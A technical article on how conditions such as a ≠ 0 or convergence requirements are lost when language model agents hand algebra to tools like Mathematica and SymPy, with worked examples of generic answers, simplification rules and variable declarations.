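# Dropped validity conditions when language model agents delegate work to symbolic tools

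## What a validity condition is and where an agent can lose it

Many formulas in algebra are true only under certain conditions. For example, the equation ax = b has the solution x = b/a only if a is not zero. Language model agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by sending requests to other programs, often hand algebra, optimisation and logic to software that computes by exact rules. The software returns a formula and the agent reports it to the user, but the condition can be lost somewhere in this exchange. The user then has a formula that is correct for nearly every value but wrong or meaningless for the rest, with no indication of which values are the exceptions.

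### Agents, tool calls and symbolic tools

A large language model produces text but does not run programs by itself. An agent connects the model to programs that it can call repeatedly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", and Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, adds that the loop is meant to achieve a goal.

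A tool call is the request that the model writes when it needs one of these programs. It contains either the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format or a piece of code to run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual exchange. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call and stops. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then makes another call or gives a final answer. The model receives only the result from the tool, and the tool normally receives the arguments without the user's question. A condition can therefore pass between model and tool only if the request or the result contains it.

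Computer algebra systems are one of several kinds of symbolic tool. They manipulate formulas to solve equations, differentiate, integrate and simplify. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, compare this work to what an applied mathematician would do with pencil and paper. Mathematica and Maple are commercial systems, and SymPy is a free one for Python.

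An optimisation solver takes a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as a cost, and constraints on the variables. It searches for the best values that satisfy the constraints. A logic solver takes a set of logical statements, often including arithmetic, and determines whether any values make them all true at once.

People use proof assistants to establish general statements rather than to compute particular answers. Every proof must proceed strictly from formal axioms so that the program can check each step. Sarma and Hay remark that building such a proof is often harder than the most rigorous work in pure mathematics.

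A code interpreter is an isolated computing environment in which the model's own code runs. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* executes Python, and Amazon's version for agents has SymPy already installed, according to AWS's *Pre-installed libraries*. A model can therefore use a code interpreter to reach a computer algebra system such as SymPy.

### Validity conditions and their main kinds

A validity condition is a requirement that must hold for a result to be true. Neuper (2012), in *Automated Generation of User Guidance by Combining Computation and Deduction*, gives a formal version of the idea for software that teaches mathematics. A problem has inputs I, outputs O, a precondition p(I) on the inputs, and a postcondition q(I, O) that a correct output must satisfy. A formula S(I) solves the problem if

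for all I: p(I) ⇒ (for all O: O = S(I) ⇒ q(I, O)).

For ax = b, the inputs are a and b, the output is x, the postcondition is the equation itself, the formula is b/a, and the precondition is a ≠ 0. If the precondition is deleted, the statement becomes the false claim that b/a solves the equation for every a and b. The formula S(I) stays the same, so a reader who looks only at the formula cannot notice the deletion.

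Neuper's example is to find the largest cross-shaped coil core that fits inside a circle of radius r, with the precondition 0 < r. This condition comes with the problem, but others arise during the work. In Neuper's prototype system, ISAC, a store of background facts starts with the preconditions and then collects the assumptions that individual steps generate. For example, dividing both sides of ax = b by a adds the condition a ≠ 0. Where a condition originates affects where an agent is likely to lose it, because the agent has to pass the problem's conditions to the tool and get back any that arise inside it.

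The most basic kind of condition is a domain restriction, which fixes what sort of number a variable may be. The equation eˣ = 1 has only the solution 0 over the real numbers, but over the complex numbers it has infinitely many, 2nπi for every integer n. SymPy's documentation uses this equation to illustrate the difference. Restricting a variable to integers is a special case, but it causes enough trouble to count separately. Wolfram's *Solve*, the manual page for Mathematica's main equation solver, includes the equation (x⁴ − 1)(x⁴ − 4) = 0, which has eight complex solutions, of which four are real and two are integers. In practice, the integer requirement usually comes from the thing being counted. If a truck holds 40 crates, dividing 130 crates by 40 gives 3.25, but the company needs four trucks.

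Some validity conditions require a denominator to be nonzero. For example, the solution x = b/a of ax = b is valid only if a ≠ 0. Closely related conditions restrict the signs of parameters. The equation x² = a has the real solutions √a and −√a when a is positive, and no real solution when a is negative.

Every nonzero number has two square roots and three cube roots, and a complex logarithm has infinitely many values, so a program has to choose one by convention, called the principal branch. The rule √(x²) = x then holds for positive x but fails for negative x, where the root is −x. SymPy leaves √(x²) unchanged unless the user has declared x positive. Similarly, log(x²) = 2 log x is safe only for positive x. The convention can also remove solutions that a student would accept. The real cube root of −8 is −2, but the principal one is the complex number 1 + √3·i. SymPy's *Solvers* gives an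 example of an equation with a cube root where the program omits the solution 1/3 by default for this reason.

Convergence conditions apply to infinite sums and integrals. The sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r) when r lies strictly between −1 and 1. At r = 2 the formula gives −1, but the sum grows without limit.

These kinds of condition differ in how many values they exclude. The condition a ≠ 0 rules out one value. A sign, branch or convergence condition rules out entire ranges, and a whole-number requirement rules out nearly every value. A spot check with a few random numbers will therefore probably expose a lost convergence condition, but almost never a lost condition that a denominator is nonzero.

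### The equation ax = b from request to answer

Suppose a user asks an agent to solve ax = b for x. The model writes the Mathematica call `Solve[a x == b, x]`. Mathematica returns `{{x -> b/a}}`, which means that b/a replaces x. The agent tells the user that the solution is x = b/a.

If a is not zero, this answer is right and is the only solution. If a is zero, the left side is zero for every x, so the equation becomes 0 = b. It then has no solution if b is not zero, and every x is a solution if b is zero. The answer omits both of these cases, and a note that the formula is "undefined at a = 0" would not distinguish them.

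The first half of this exchange happened in 2008, without any agent. A user of Mathematica named Aaron Fude asked on a mailing list how to obtain the separate cases, since `Solve` had given him only b/a. Gulliet (2008), in *Re: Different cases in Solve*, pointed him to another command, `Reduce`, and showed its output:

`(b == 0 && a == 0) || (a != 0 && x == b/a)`

Here `&&` means "and", `||` means "or" and `!=` means "is not equal to". Kozlowski (2008) explained in a second reply that the line means either a and b are both zero and x can be any number, or a is nonzero and x = b/a. The line has no clause for the case without a solution, so a reader or a model has to infer that there is no solution when neither alternative holds.

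Longer equations have more cases. Wolfram's *Manipulating Equations and Inequalities* lists three in the complete solution of the general quadratic ax² + bx + c = 0: the quadratic formula if a is nonzero, the solution of a linear equation if a is zero, and no restriction on x if a, b and c are all zero.

### Three points of loss

In the exchange above, the condition can disappear in the call, in the tool or in the answer.

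An agent loses a condition in the call when the user or the problem supplies it and the agent leaves it out of the request. Suppose the user had explained that a is the number of machines running, and that on some nights none run. `Solve[a x == b, x]` doesn't include this information, although the model could have used `Reduce` or sent a second call for a = 0. An agent can omit a sign condition in the same way. In an example from SymPy, x² − 1 = 0 has the solutions −1 and 1 for an ordinary symbol, but only 1 for a symbol declared positive. If the model omits that declaration, a user who wanted a length also gets the spurious solution −1.

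The tool loses a condition when it returns a formula without the requirement the formula depends on. According to Wolfram, `Solve` by default drops "≠" conditions on parameters that vary continuously, which the documentation illustrates with the equation ax = 1. The resulting answer is generic, meaning that it is right for almost all values of the parameters. The option `MaxExtraConditions` restores the dropped conditions. Similarly, in an example from SymPy's documentation, the program solves ax + b − 2x − 3 = 0 for a and returns −b/x + (2x + 3)/x without the condition x ≠ 0. Some proof assistants and logic solvers avoid such exceptions by using totalised operations, which are defined for every input, such as a division that yields zero whenever the divisor is zero.

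An agent can omit a condition from its answer even when the tool returned it. If the model had called `Reduce`, the conversation would have included the requirement a ≠ 0, but the agent could still have reported only x = b/a. The condition can also be lost during long tasks, when agents compress their earlier history to save space. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compression can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. It also lists deleting old tool results among the safest forms of compression, but that advice is doubtful for this kind of work if the raw result is the only place that contains a ≠ 0.

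A model can still recover a condition that was lost in the call or the tool. If it receives b/a, it can look at the denominator and add "for a ≠ 0", and a condition missing from the call is still in the user's message. Once the answer has been sent, only the user can restore the condition. Developers who log the request, the result and the answer can at least find out later where the condition was lost by checking each one for it.

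### Arithmetic mistakes, crashes and silent errors

A dropped condition is harder to detect than an arithmetic mistake. If the agent had solved ax = b and answered x = a/b, a single test would expose the error: with a = 2 and b = 6, the formula gives 1/3, and twice 1/3 is not 6. The formula b/a gives 3, which is correct, and it passes every other test in which a is not zero. Rechecking the algebra will not reveal the missing condition either, because the algebra is correct for every nonzero a.

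A dropped validity condition is a silent error, a wrong or incomplete result that comes with no error message. OpenAI describes how a model can keep rewriting and running code that fails until it succeeds, but a dropped condition doesn't trigger this repair because the code has already run successfully. Repeated repair could even cause a silent error. Kozlowski cautioned that `Reduce`, because it aims at a complete solution, may take very long on a complicated equation or fail on it, where `Solve` might still return something. An agent that tries one command after another until something runs may therefore replace a visible failure with a silent error.

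The loss matters because people reuse formulas. The expression b/a looks exact, with no rounding error or margin of uncertainty, so the user has little reason to suspect an exception and may put a = 0 into it weeks later. The mildest outcome is a division-by-zero error in a spreadsheet. It is worse if the division has cancelled in the meantime. If a later formula contains the product a·x, an algebra system will simplify a·(b/a) to b and return b at a = 0, although zero times any x is zero. Sarma and Hay give an example in which a computer algebra system simplifies a fraction by cancellation before solving an equation, then returns x = 1, where the original expression is indeterminate. The equation (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 shows how this can happen, since cancellation leaves only x − 1 = 0.

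Substitution can also hide a valid answer. Sarma and Hay's other example is the integral of xⁿ, for which the system returns xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). At n = −1 this formula is undefined, but the integral exists and is the natural logarithm of x. Violating a condition doesn't always produce an error. For example, 1/(1 − r) returns 2 at r = ½, where its condition holds, and −1 at r = 2, where it doesn't.

Errors of this sort can spread through later steps, and Sarma and Hay suggest that one might trust a result less if the computer algebra system was used early in the computation. The same concern applies to an agent that derives a formula in its first tool call and substitutes numbers into it many calls later.

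## Why computer algebra systems return answers without their conditions

A computer algebra system asked to solve ax = b for x may return b/a without the condition a ≠ 0. Its designers chose to return the formula that holds for almost every value of a, and they made similar choices for integrals, differential equations and simplification. An agent can therefore write a correct tool call and still receive a formula without its exceptions.

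### Generic answers and the specialization problem

*Integrals of functions containing parameters* (Corless, Jeffrey and Stoutemyer, 2020) distinguishes two ways to answer a problem that contains parameters. A comprehensive answer lists a separate formula for every special case of the parameters. A generic answer is the formula from that list that holds for the widest range of values. This definition of "generic" is informal, because the choice of formula can depend on taste. Specialization means substituting particular values into a formula, and the specialization problem is that a generic formula can fail when someone does this.

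Their simplest example is the antiderivative of z^α, meaning a function whose derivative is z^α:

∫ z^α dz = ln z if α = −1, and z^(α+1)/(α+1) otherwise.

Computer algebra systems commonly return only z^(α+1)/(α+1) for the integral of z^α, which gives 1/0 at α = −1, as in Sarma and Hay's example. Taking a limit doesn't help, because the formula grows without bound as α approaches −1. At z = 2 and α = −0.99 it gives about 100.70, whereas ln z, the antiderivative at α = −1, is about 0.69 at z = 2.

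The order of the steps matters too. Corless and colleagues report that in Maple, integrating before setting the exponent to −1 causes a division-by-zero error, while setting the exponent first gives the logarithm. If the exponent is already known, an agent can avoid the problem by substituting it before integrating. Often the exponent isn't known yet, because it may depend on an intermediate result, and much of the usefulness of algebra comes from working with a formula before anyone has the numbers.

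### An integral with six outcomes

With more parameters the comprehensive answer soon becomes long. Corless and colleagues take an integral with three parameters, α, σ and λ, from a Russian table of 1948:

∫ (α^(σz) − α^(λz))² dz = [α^(2λz)/λ + α^(2σz)/σ − 4α^((λ+σ)z)/(λ+σ)] / (2 ln α)

Maple, Mathematica and Matlab's symbolic toolbox reportedly all return something equivalent to the right-hand side. That expression fails when α is 0 or 1, when λ or σ is 0, when λ = −σ, and for combinations of these values. The complete answer has six different outcomes.

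| Parameters | Antiderivative |
|---|---|
| λ = −σ, neither zero, α not 0 or 1 | (α^(2λz) − α^(−2λz))/(2λ ln α) − 2z |
| σ = 0, λ not zero, α not 0 or 1 | z + α^(λz)(α^(λz) − 4)/(2λ ln α) |
| λ = 0, σ not zero, α not 0 or 1 | z + α^(σz)(α^(σz) − 4)/(2σ ln α) |
| α = 1, or λ = σ = 0 with α not zero | 0 |
| α = 0 | 0 or indeterminate, depending on the exponents |
| All other values | the generic formula |

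The problem itself is ordinary at most of these values, and only the formula for the integral fails. When σ = 0, for example, the function to integrate is (1 − α^(λz))², which is well defined.

A mathematician might avoid some of the cases by rewriting α^(σz) as e^(pz) at the start to reduce the number of parameters. Corless and colleagues answer that a computer algebra system has to work with the expression that a user or another program submits, and that such simplifications are surprisingly hard to find automatically. When an agent calls the system, it likewise has to work with the expression the model submits, and the form the model chooses determines which exceptions the formula will have.

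### Resonance in a driven oscillator

In some problems the excluded value is the one of most practical interest. A weight on a frictionless spring, with a periodic force acting on it, obeys the equation

x″(t) + k²x(t) = cos ωt,

where k is the natural frequency of the spring and ω is the frequency of the force. The generic solution is

x(t) = C₁ cos kt + C₂ sin kt + cos ωt/(k² − ω²),

where C₁ and C₂ depend on how the motion starts. The last term is the particular solution, the part that the force contributes. With k = 1 and ω = 0.99, it swings between about −50 and 50. If ω = k, its denominator is zero and the formula fails. The correct particular solution is then t·sin(kt)/(2k), whose swings keep growing with time. This is resonance, a standard topic in physics and engineering courses.

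Corless and colleagues reported in 2020 that Mathematica and Maple returned the generic solution without stating any conditions. To find the resonant solution, the user had to set ω = k and run the solver again. *ParameterizedFunctionIntegrate*, Stoutemyer and Jain's documentation of a Mathematica add-on from 2020 and 2021, shows the same omission in `DSolve`, Mathematica's command for differential equations.

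The special cases first go missing during integration. Variation of parameters, a standard method, builds the particular solution from two antiderivatives. If the integration routine returns only generic antiderivatives, the differential equation solver has no special cases to pass on. Corless and colleagues therefore want comprehensive results at every level, starting with basic operations such as limits and series.

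### Why designers return one case

One reason systems return only the generic case is that a comprehensive answer can have too many cases. If a sum has ten terms, each with its own parameter, and each parameter has one exceptional value, a comprehensive answer could need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. Stoutemyer (2011), in *Ten commandments for good default expression simplification*, favours piecewise results, which give different formulas under different conditions, but concedes that they can become "combinatorially cluttered" when a system combines them. Corless and colleagues likewise say that designers are reluctant to return comprehensive answers partly because the computations can become unmanageable. They add that many users might find such answers too much information, though they cite no survey of users.

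Printed tables of integrals list special cases as separate entries, so a reader who looks up a general formula may see the exception elsewhere in the table. A computer algebra system returns one result at a time, with no neighbouring entries to browse.

The wiki of FriCAS, a free computer algebra system, points out that no general procedure can decide whether a mathematical expression equals zero. A system therefore can't always determine whether a denominator is zero. It could refuse to divide by anything it hasn't proved nonzero, but this would severely limit what it could compute. FriCAS instead computes mostly in algebraic settings where it can test for zero, even if they differ from the one the user had in mind.

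A system could also prompt the user for the missing condition. SageMath, which uses the program Maxima for much of its calculus, does this for ∫ xⁿ dx. In the example in SageMath's *Symbolic Integration*, the computation stops with the question "Is n equal to -1?" SageMath then returns xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) if the user declares n > 0, and log x if the user declares n = −1.

Stoutemyer sees several drawbacks to such questions. The part of the expression that prompts a question may later cancel, making the answer irrelevant. The question may concern a variable that the system created internally, which would baffle the user. Some programs also run with nobody present to reply, and in that case he recommends that the system assume the most likely answer and visibly add the assumption to the input.

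A question like SageMath's helps an agent by naming the exceptional value. But if the model responds by declaring n > 0, as in the manual, SageMath returns the formula without a condition. The model then has to keep track of its assumption and work out that n > 0 is stricter than necessary, since the formula holds for every n except −1.

Corless and colleagues write that generic results delighted implementers and users in the early days of computer algebra. They argue that implementers should now revisit integration, equation solving, limits and series and make as many results as possible comprehensive.

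### Conditions lost in automatic rewriting

Systems can also drop conditions when simplifying an expression. Johansson (2020), in *FunGrim*, notes that many computer algebra systems automatically simplify x/x to 1, although x/x is undefined at x = 0. FriCAS also rewrites sin(x)/sin(x) as 1, although the quotient is undefined at every multiple of π.

Whether this is an error depends on what x represents. x/x always equals 1 if x is a formal symbol, as in polynomial algebra, but only for nonzero x if x represents a number. Johansson observes that some systems use the same symbols for both purposes and calls this ambiguity a frequent source of bugs.

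Stoutemyer defends such cancellations as improvements because the simplified form agrees with the original wherever the original has a value, fills the gap with the natural limit, and avoids rounding trouble near the gap. He adds that the gap often came from an earlier step or from how someone modelled the problem. For example, a common normalisation rewrites cx + 1 as c(x + 1/c), which introduces a division by c.

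This defence is convincing when the division arises only from the algebra, but less so when the exception has a meaning in the user's problem. Suppose n items cost 5n dollars in total. The average cost, 5n/n, simplifies to 5, but there is no average when n is 0. The algebra system receives only the expression, so it can't tell which case applies. The agent also has the user's question, so it could check.

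With two variables, there may be no natural value to fill in where an expression is undefined. In an example from FriCAS, setting x and y to 0 together in x/(x + y) causes a division by zero. Setting y to 0 first gives x/x, which simplifies to 1, while setting x to 0 first gives 0. An agent that substitutes values one at a time can therefore get either answer without an error message.

Rewriting an expression can create exceptions as well as remove them. Stoutemyer gives the example of x/(cx − 1), which equals −x when c = 0. Integration routines often split this fraction into 1/(c(cx − 1)) + 1/c, which is undefined at c = 0. The antiderivative they then return, ln(cx − 1)/c² + x/c, is also undefined there, although the correct answer at c = 0 is −x²/2.

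Simplifying √(x²) to x is more dangerous than cancellation because it fails for a whole range of values. SymPy does not make this simplification by default because it treats a symbol as complex unless the user declares otherwise, according to *SymPy's Architecture* (Brown University).

Cook (2026), in *Simplifying expressions in SymPy*, found that SymPy also leaves √(x − 1)·√(x + 1) unchanged instead of merging it into √(x² − 1). The two differ at x = −2, where the product is −√3 and the merged root is √3. SymPy merged the roots once he declared x real and nonnegative.

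Current behaviour varies with the kind of condition. FriCAS cancels common factors by default, while SymPy avoids root simplifications that fail over a whole range of values. SymPy's equation solver can still omit a condition that excludes a single value, such as x ≠ 0.

Even isolated exceptions to simplification rules can cause serious errors when the rules interact. Johansson used Mathematica to derive the false result e = 2 by evaluating the hypergeometric function ₁F₁(a, b, 1) at a = b = −1 with two sequences of substitutions. One rule gives e whenever a = b. Another gives 1 − 1/b when a = −1, which equals 2 at b = −1. The rules contradict each other when a and b are the same zero or negative integer. SymPy had the same problem in 2020.

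### Conditional and piecewise results

Stoutemyer proposed ten goals for simplification, four of which concern conditions. A simplified result should equal the input wherever the input is defined and the variables take values that the user allows. If no single formula can achieve this, the system should return a piecewise result or add a constraint to the input, preferably after asking the user. When a simplified result is defined at points where the input was not, users should be able to have the system attach a constraint, so that z(z − π)/(z − π) becomes z with the note z ≠ π. The system should also carry constraints into later results and return "undefined" when a forbidden value is substituted.

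Stoutemyer had a personal reason for the last goal. Most publications of Cardano's formula for cubic equations don't mention that it can be wrong when the coefficients are not real, and he lists himself among the programmers who misused it. He also proposed limiting clutter by having the system abbreviate a long constraint on screen, keep the full version internally, and include it whenever a user copies the result elsewhere.

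Current systems meet these goals only in part, and how well they do so depends on the command. Wolfram Research's *Integrate*, the manual page for Mathematica's integration command, states that the command gives indefinite integrals that are correct for "almost all values of parameters". For definite integrals, the same command by default reports conditions that ensure convergence. Stoutemyer and Jain show that Mathematica returns the antiderivative of z^α without a condition but adds one when the user integrates z^α from 0 to 1.

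The `GenerateConditions` setting controls this behaviour. According to Wolfram Research's *GenerateConditions* (1996, last updated 2008), `True` returns every necessary condition, `False` returns none, and `Automatic` returns a condition "only if it is not generically satisfied". Definite integrals use `Automatic`, which omits conditions such as a ≠ 0, because almost every number satisfies them, but keeps conditions that exclude a whole range of values.

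Wolfram Research's *When do I use GenerateConditions and Assumptions with Integrate or Sum?* gives the example of integrating 1/(x + a) from 0 to 1. Mathematica returns log(1 + a) − log(a) with the condition that a is not a real number from −1 to 0. For those values, the denominator is zero somewhere from x = 0 to x = 1.

Other Mathematica commands omit even range conditions by default. In an example on the same support page, `Sum` returns 1/(1 − x) for 1 + x + x² + … and adds |x| < 1 only when the user sets `GenerateConditions` to `True`. The Fourier transform command also has this setting off by default. Even if Mathematica has reported conditions for one integral, a model can't infer that a result returned without conditions always holds.

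SymPy is more explicit by default when an integral may not converge. According to the SymPy 1.14 manual, it returns definite improper integrals as piecewise results that include their convergence conditions. The routines the manual lists for trigonometric antiderivatives and for the Risch algorithm, a general method of integration, also default to `'piecewise'`. A user can set the `conds` option to `'separate'` to receive the conditions alongside the formula, or to `'none'` to discard them, so an agent that chooses `'none'` for a tidier formula removes the conditions itself.

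Mathcad, an engineering calculation program, has an optional keyword, `fully`, that users add to obtain an integral's solutions for different values of its coefficients, according to PTC's *Example*.

| System and operation | Default result | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, indefinite integral | generic formula without conditions | use an add-on |
| Mathematica, definite integral | convergence conditions included | `GenerateConditions -> False` drops them |
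| Mathematica, infinite sum | formula without conditions | `GenerateConditions -> True` adds them |
| SymPy, definite improper integral | piecewise result with convergence conditions | `conds='none'` drops them |
| SageMath, integral of xⁿ | question about n = −1, no formula | declare an assumption |
| FriCAS, integral of xⁿ | generic formula without conditions | set n = −1 before integrating |
| Mathcad, symbolic integral | formula without the full list of cases | `fully` adds the cases |

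Corless and colleagues (2020) describe Maple returning generic results for both integrals and the oscillator. An older complaint, in Texas A&M University's *Miscellaneous bugs* (about 2001), is that Maple gave the limit of ax + 5 as x tends to infinity as infinity with the sign of a. This is wrong at a = 0, where the limit is 5. Declaring a = 0 in advance produced 0, which is also wrong. This complaint is about 25 years old, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would receive from Maple now.

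The Mathematica add-on by Stoutemyer and Jain shows what a comprehensive default would involve. For the antiderivative of z^α, its "Generic" setting gives Mathematica's usual formula. "Conditional" attaches the condition, so substituting α = −1 returns `Undefined`. The default, "Comprehensive", gives a piecewise answer that includes the logarithm. Each step up takes more computing time, and the add-on limits each subtask to four seconds by default. Restricting the variables to real numbers often makes the answer longer and slower to compute.

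The conditions a system does return can be wrong. In a 2014 Wolfram Community discussion, *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, the Wolfram developer Daniel Lichtblau examined the integral of e^(−pt)·sinh³(t) from zero to infinity. Mathematica had returned the correct formula, 6/(9 − 10p² + p⁴), but with the condition that p is a real number between 0 and 1. The integral converges only for p greater than 3, so at p = ½ the formula gives a plausible 0.91 for an integral that is infinite. Lichtblau traced the error to a simple bug, already fixed in the version then in development.

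A computer algebra system can omit even a correct condition from its output if the caller supplied it. When the user tells Mathematica that a > 0, it returns the integral of 1/(x + a) as log(1 + 1/a) with no condition. Wolfram Research recommends supplying such assumptions because the output is simpler, but warns that the user must remember them. In an agent's conversation, the tool call may be the only record of a > 0.

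### Constants of integration that make a formula continuous

A system can instead choose a formula that approaches the correct answer at each exception, rather than list the exceptions. Corless and colleagues credit the idea to William Kahan, who may have circulated it informally as early as 1959. It works because an antiderivative is unique only up to a constant, and that constant can depend on α, though not on z.

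For z^α, let ε = α + 1. Then

z^(α+1)/(α+1) = e^(ε ln z)/ε = 1/ε + ln z + terms that vanish as ε approaches 0.

The term 1/ε causes the failure. Because it doesn't contain z, subtracting it gives another valid antiderivative, (z^(α+1) − 1)/(α+1), which approaches ln z as α approaches −1. At z = 2 and α = −0.99, this formula gives 0.696, close to ln 2, while the original formula gave 100.70.

Corless and colleagues turn this into a general method. They integrate from a fixed point A to z, which gives G(z) − G(A) for a generic antiderivative G. Any blow-up that depends only on the parameters occurs in both terms and cancels. For z^α they take A = 1. For the three-parameter integral, A = 0 gives a single expression whose limits reproduce the special formulas.

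The method also recovers the solution at resonance. Adding a suitable constant to one of the two antiderivatives changes the particular solution to (cos ωt − cos kt)/(k² − ω²). The extra term is a multiple of cos kt, which the general solution already contains through C₁. As ω approaches k, the numerator and denominator both approach zero, and their ratio approaches t·sin(kt)/(2k).

To benefit from this, an agent would have to take a limit, because substituting α = −1 directly now gives 0/0 instead of 1/0. FriCAS illustrates the problem with the antiderivative of sinh(ax). The usual answer, cosh(ax)/a, fails at a = 0. The alternative, (cosh(ax) − 1)/a, has a limit there, but substituting a = 0 still causes a division by zero. Close to the exceptional value, subtracting two nearly equal numbers can also destroy numerical precision.

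A suitable constant doesn't always exist. If the range of integration is infinite, the integral itself may jump at some value of a parameter, as ∫ sin(pt)/t dt from −∞ to x does at p = 0. The method also works only for integration. The solution of ax = b, for example, has no free constant to adjust.

Users have resisted the method too. One of the three authors built Kahan's formula for z^α into an early computer algebra program, which drew complaints that were "immediate, numerous and strong". Even many mathematics teachers called the result incorrect, although it differed from the textbook answer only by a constant. Another author taught the idea to beginning calculus students, who hated it. These are anecdotes about an unfamiliar constant, so they don't show that users would also reject a short note such as "for α ≠ −1".

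### Formula libraries with explicit assumptions

A formula library can store each formula with its conditions so that no one has to reconstruct them later. For example, Wolfram Research's functions site lists the integral of t^k·sin(t) from zero to infinity with the requirement that the real part of k lies between −2 and 0. However, Johansson found a pair of formulas on that site with the same contradiction that had let him "prove" e = 2.

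His own library, FunGrim, states assumptions for the variables in every formula. In 2020 it had about 2,600 entries, mostly handwritten, and covered perhaps a tenth of what a good general reference on special functions needs. The accompanying program, Pygrim, may apply a rule only when the user's assumptions guarantee that the value stays the same. For example, it leaves x/x unchanged even after the user declares that x is a complex number, and returns 1 only when the user adds the assumption x ≠ 0.

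Pygrim can also return separate cases. For one hypergeometric function of x, it gives −log(1 − x)/x when x ≠ 0 and 1 when x = 0. If the user has already excluded zero, it returns the formula alone.

People can still write the wrong assumptions. Johansson tested the library by generating values that satisfied each entry's assumptions and checking whether the formula held. For the deliberately careless claim that √(x²) = x for all real x, the test passed at 0, ½, √2, π and 1 before it failed at −½. The first test of the whole library found errors in 24 of 2,618 entries. Six had incorrect assumptions, four had mathematically wrong formulas, and the rest had faulty metadata or badly constructed expressions. He estimated that the method could effectively test about three quarters of the entries.

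Pygrim is not a complete computer algebra system, and its strictness has a drawback. Stoutemyer calls it "cruel" to leave an expression unchanged until the user realises that it needs a constraint, because many users will conclude that the system can't simplify it. A model could make the same mistake, since an unchanged x/x comes with no message that the assumption x ≠ 0 is missing.

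## Assumptions left out of the call to an algebra system or code interpreter

When an agent calls an algebra system, an assumption about a variable is often stated in words in the user's question, such as "a is a positive length". The model has to translate those words into a declaration, which is code that restricts the variable's values. If it leaves the declaration out, the code usually still runs.

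### From a sentence to a declaration

Suppose a user asks for the integral of e^(−at)·sin t from t = 0 to infinity and mentions that a is a positive length. A model that uses SymPy first creates a symbol for each letter, because a and t mean nothing to Python until the code defines them. It then builds the expression from those symbols, passes it to the command `integrate` with the limits, and prints the result. The information about a belongs in the line that creates the symbol:

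`a = symbols('a', positive=True)`

The shorter line `a = symbols('a')` is also valid code, but SymPy treats a symbol without assumptions as complex, so this line allows a length to be negative or imaginary. SymPy's *Best Practices* says that assumptions are never required but recommends adding any that the user knows. Besides `positive=True`, the common ones are `real=True`, `nonnegative=True` and `integer=True`.

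Each system has its own syntax for stating assumptions. In Maple, for example, the user adds `assuming a>0` after the command. Corless writes in *Teaching Mathematics in a Mechanized Environment* that neither Maple's syntax nor SymPy's was obvious to him before he learned it.

### An integral with and without the declaration

The antiderivative of e^(−at)·sin t is

−e^(−at)·(a·sin t + cos t)/(a² + 1).

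The integral of e^(−at) sin t from t = 0 to infinity can be computed from the antiderivative −e^(−at)(a sin t + cos t)/(a² + 1), which equals −1/(a² + 1) at t = 0. If a is positive, the antiderivative shrinks to zero as t grows, so the integral is 1/(a² + 1). If a is zero, the integrand is sin t, and the running total swings between 0 and 2. If a is negative, the swings grow without limit. The integral has no value in either of these last two cases, but the formula still gives 1 at a = 0 and ½ at a = −1.

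Corless ran this integral in SymPy, with x in place of t. With no declaration for a, the result is

`Piecewise((1/(a**2 + 1), Abs(arg(a)) < pi/2), (Integral(exp(-a*t)*sin(t), (t, 0, oo)), True))`

Here `oo` means infinity and `arg(a)` is the angle of a in the complex plane. The first part gives 1/(a² + 1) when that angle is less than a right angle in either direction, which for a real number means a > 0. For every other value, SymPy returns the integral unevaluated. With `positive=True`, the result is

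`1/(a**2 + 1)`

Without an assumption, Maple instead returned an unevaluated limit, which Corless says "doesn't look like an answer". With `assuming a>0`, it too returned 1/(1 + a²).

For this integral, leaving out the declaration does no harm in SymPy as long as the model reads the whole output, which includes the condition. The condition is written in an unfamiliar form using "arg", a term Corless doubts first-year students would know. The correct declaration gives a simpler result, but the condition then appears only in the call, as it does when an assumption is supplied to Mathematica.

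A SymPy declaration such as `positive=True` describes one symbol, so it can't directly express a condition that relates two. Course notes from Texas A&M University integrate e^(at)·e^(−st) from 0 to infinity, which gives 1/(s − a) only if s is greater than a. The notes declare `a` as positive, but SymPy still returns separate cases because that doesn't establish that s is greater than a. An agent could get around this by writing s as a + d and declaring d positive.

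The same notes also compute the answer with `laplace_transform(f,t,s)[0]`. The `[0]` keeps only the first item returned, the formula, and drops the items that describe where the transform converges. A model that copies this code therefore discards the convergence condition before receiving the output.

### Declarations that have no effect

A model can declare an assumption in code and still fail to apply it. In a worksheet on CoCalc, an online service that runs SageMath, a user created two positive SymPy symbols named x and y and then asked SageMath to solve x² = 1 and y² = 1. SageMath returned all four solutions, including the negative ones. The code never assigned the positive symbols to the variables x and y, so the equations still used SageMath's unrestricted x and y. Once the code assigned the symbols and used SymPy throughout, the only solution was (1, 1). The worksheet also includes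 a more accurate SymPy version, which its author credits to ChatGPT.

SymPy treats two symbols with the same name but different assumptions as different symbols. In an example from its guide, a user declares z positive and then differentiates the text `'z**2'` with respect to z. SymPy returns 0 instead of 2z because it reads the z in the text as a new symbol without assumptions, so it treats z² as a constant. According to the guide, such mismatches generally cause no error message.

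Substitution can fail in the same way. If a user declares a, b and c real and then reads a² + b − c from text, setting all three to 1 leaves the expression unchanged. An agent could easily cause this by copying a formula from an earlier result into a new call as text. The remedy in SymPy's guide is to pass the declared symbols to the command that reads the text.

Some commands ignore the assumptions a user declares. The University of British Columbia's *Advice*, an undated page about Maple, shows that assuming x is positive lets Maple simplify √(x²) to x but doesn't restrict the solutions that `solve` returns. For x⁴ + 2x = 20, Maple listed real and complex solutions, although only x = 2 is positive. A command can also add its own assumption. According to the SymPy manual, the inverse Mellin transform treats x as positive and real whatever the user has declared.

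### Declarations that are too strong

A declaration stricter than the problem removes valid solutions. In the CoCalc example, (1, 1) is the right answer if x and y are lengths. But if they are positions to the left or right of a fixed point, the other three solutions are equally valid, and `positive=True` removes them without a warning.

A model can accidentally exclude zero when it declares a variable positive. Suppose a ball's height after t seconds is 15t − 5t², and a user asks when the ball is at ground level. The answers are t = 0 and t = 3. A model might declare t positive because elapsed time can't be negative, and SymPy would then return only 3. The declaration `nonnegative=True` keeps both. Stronger declarations often produce shorter results, so a model that favors short formulas may choose a declaration that the question doesn't support.

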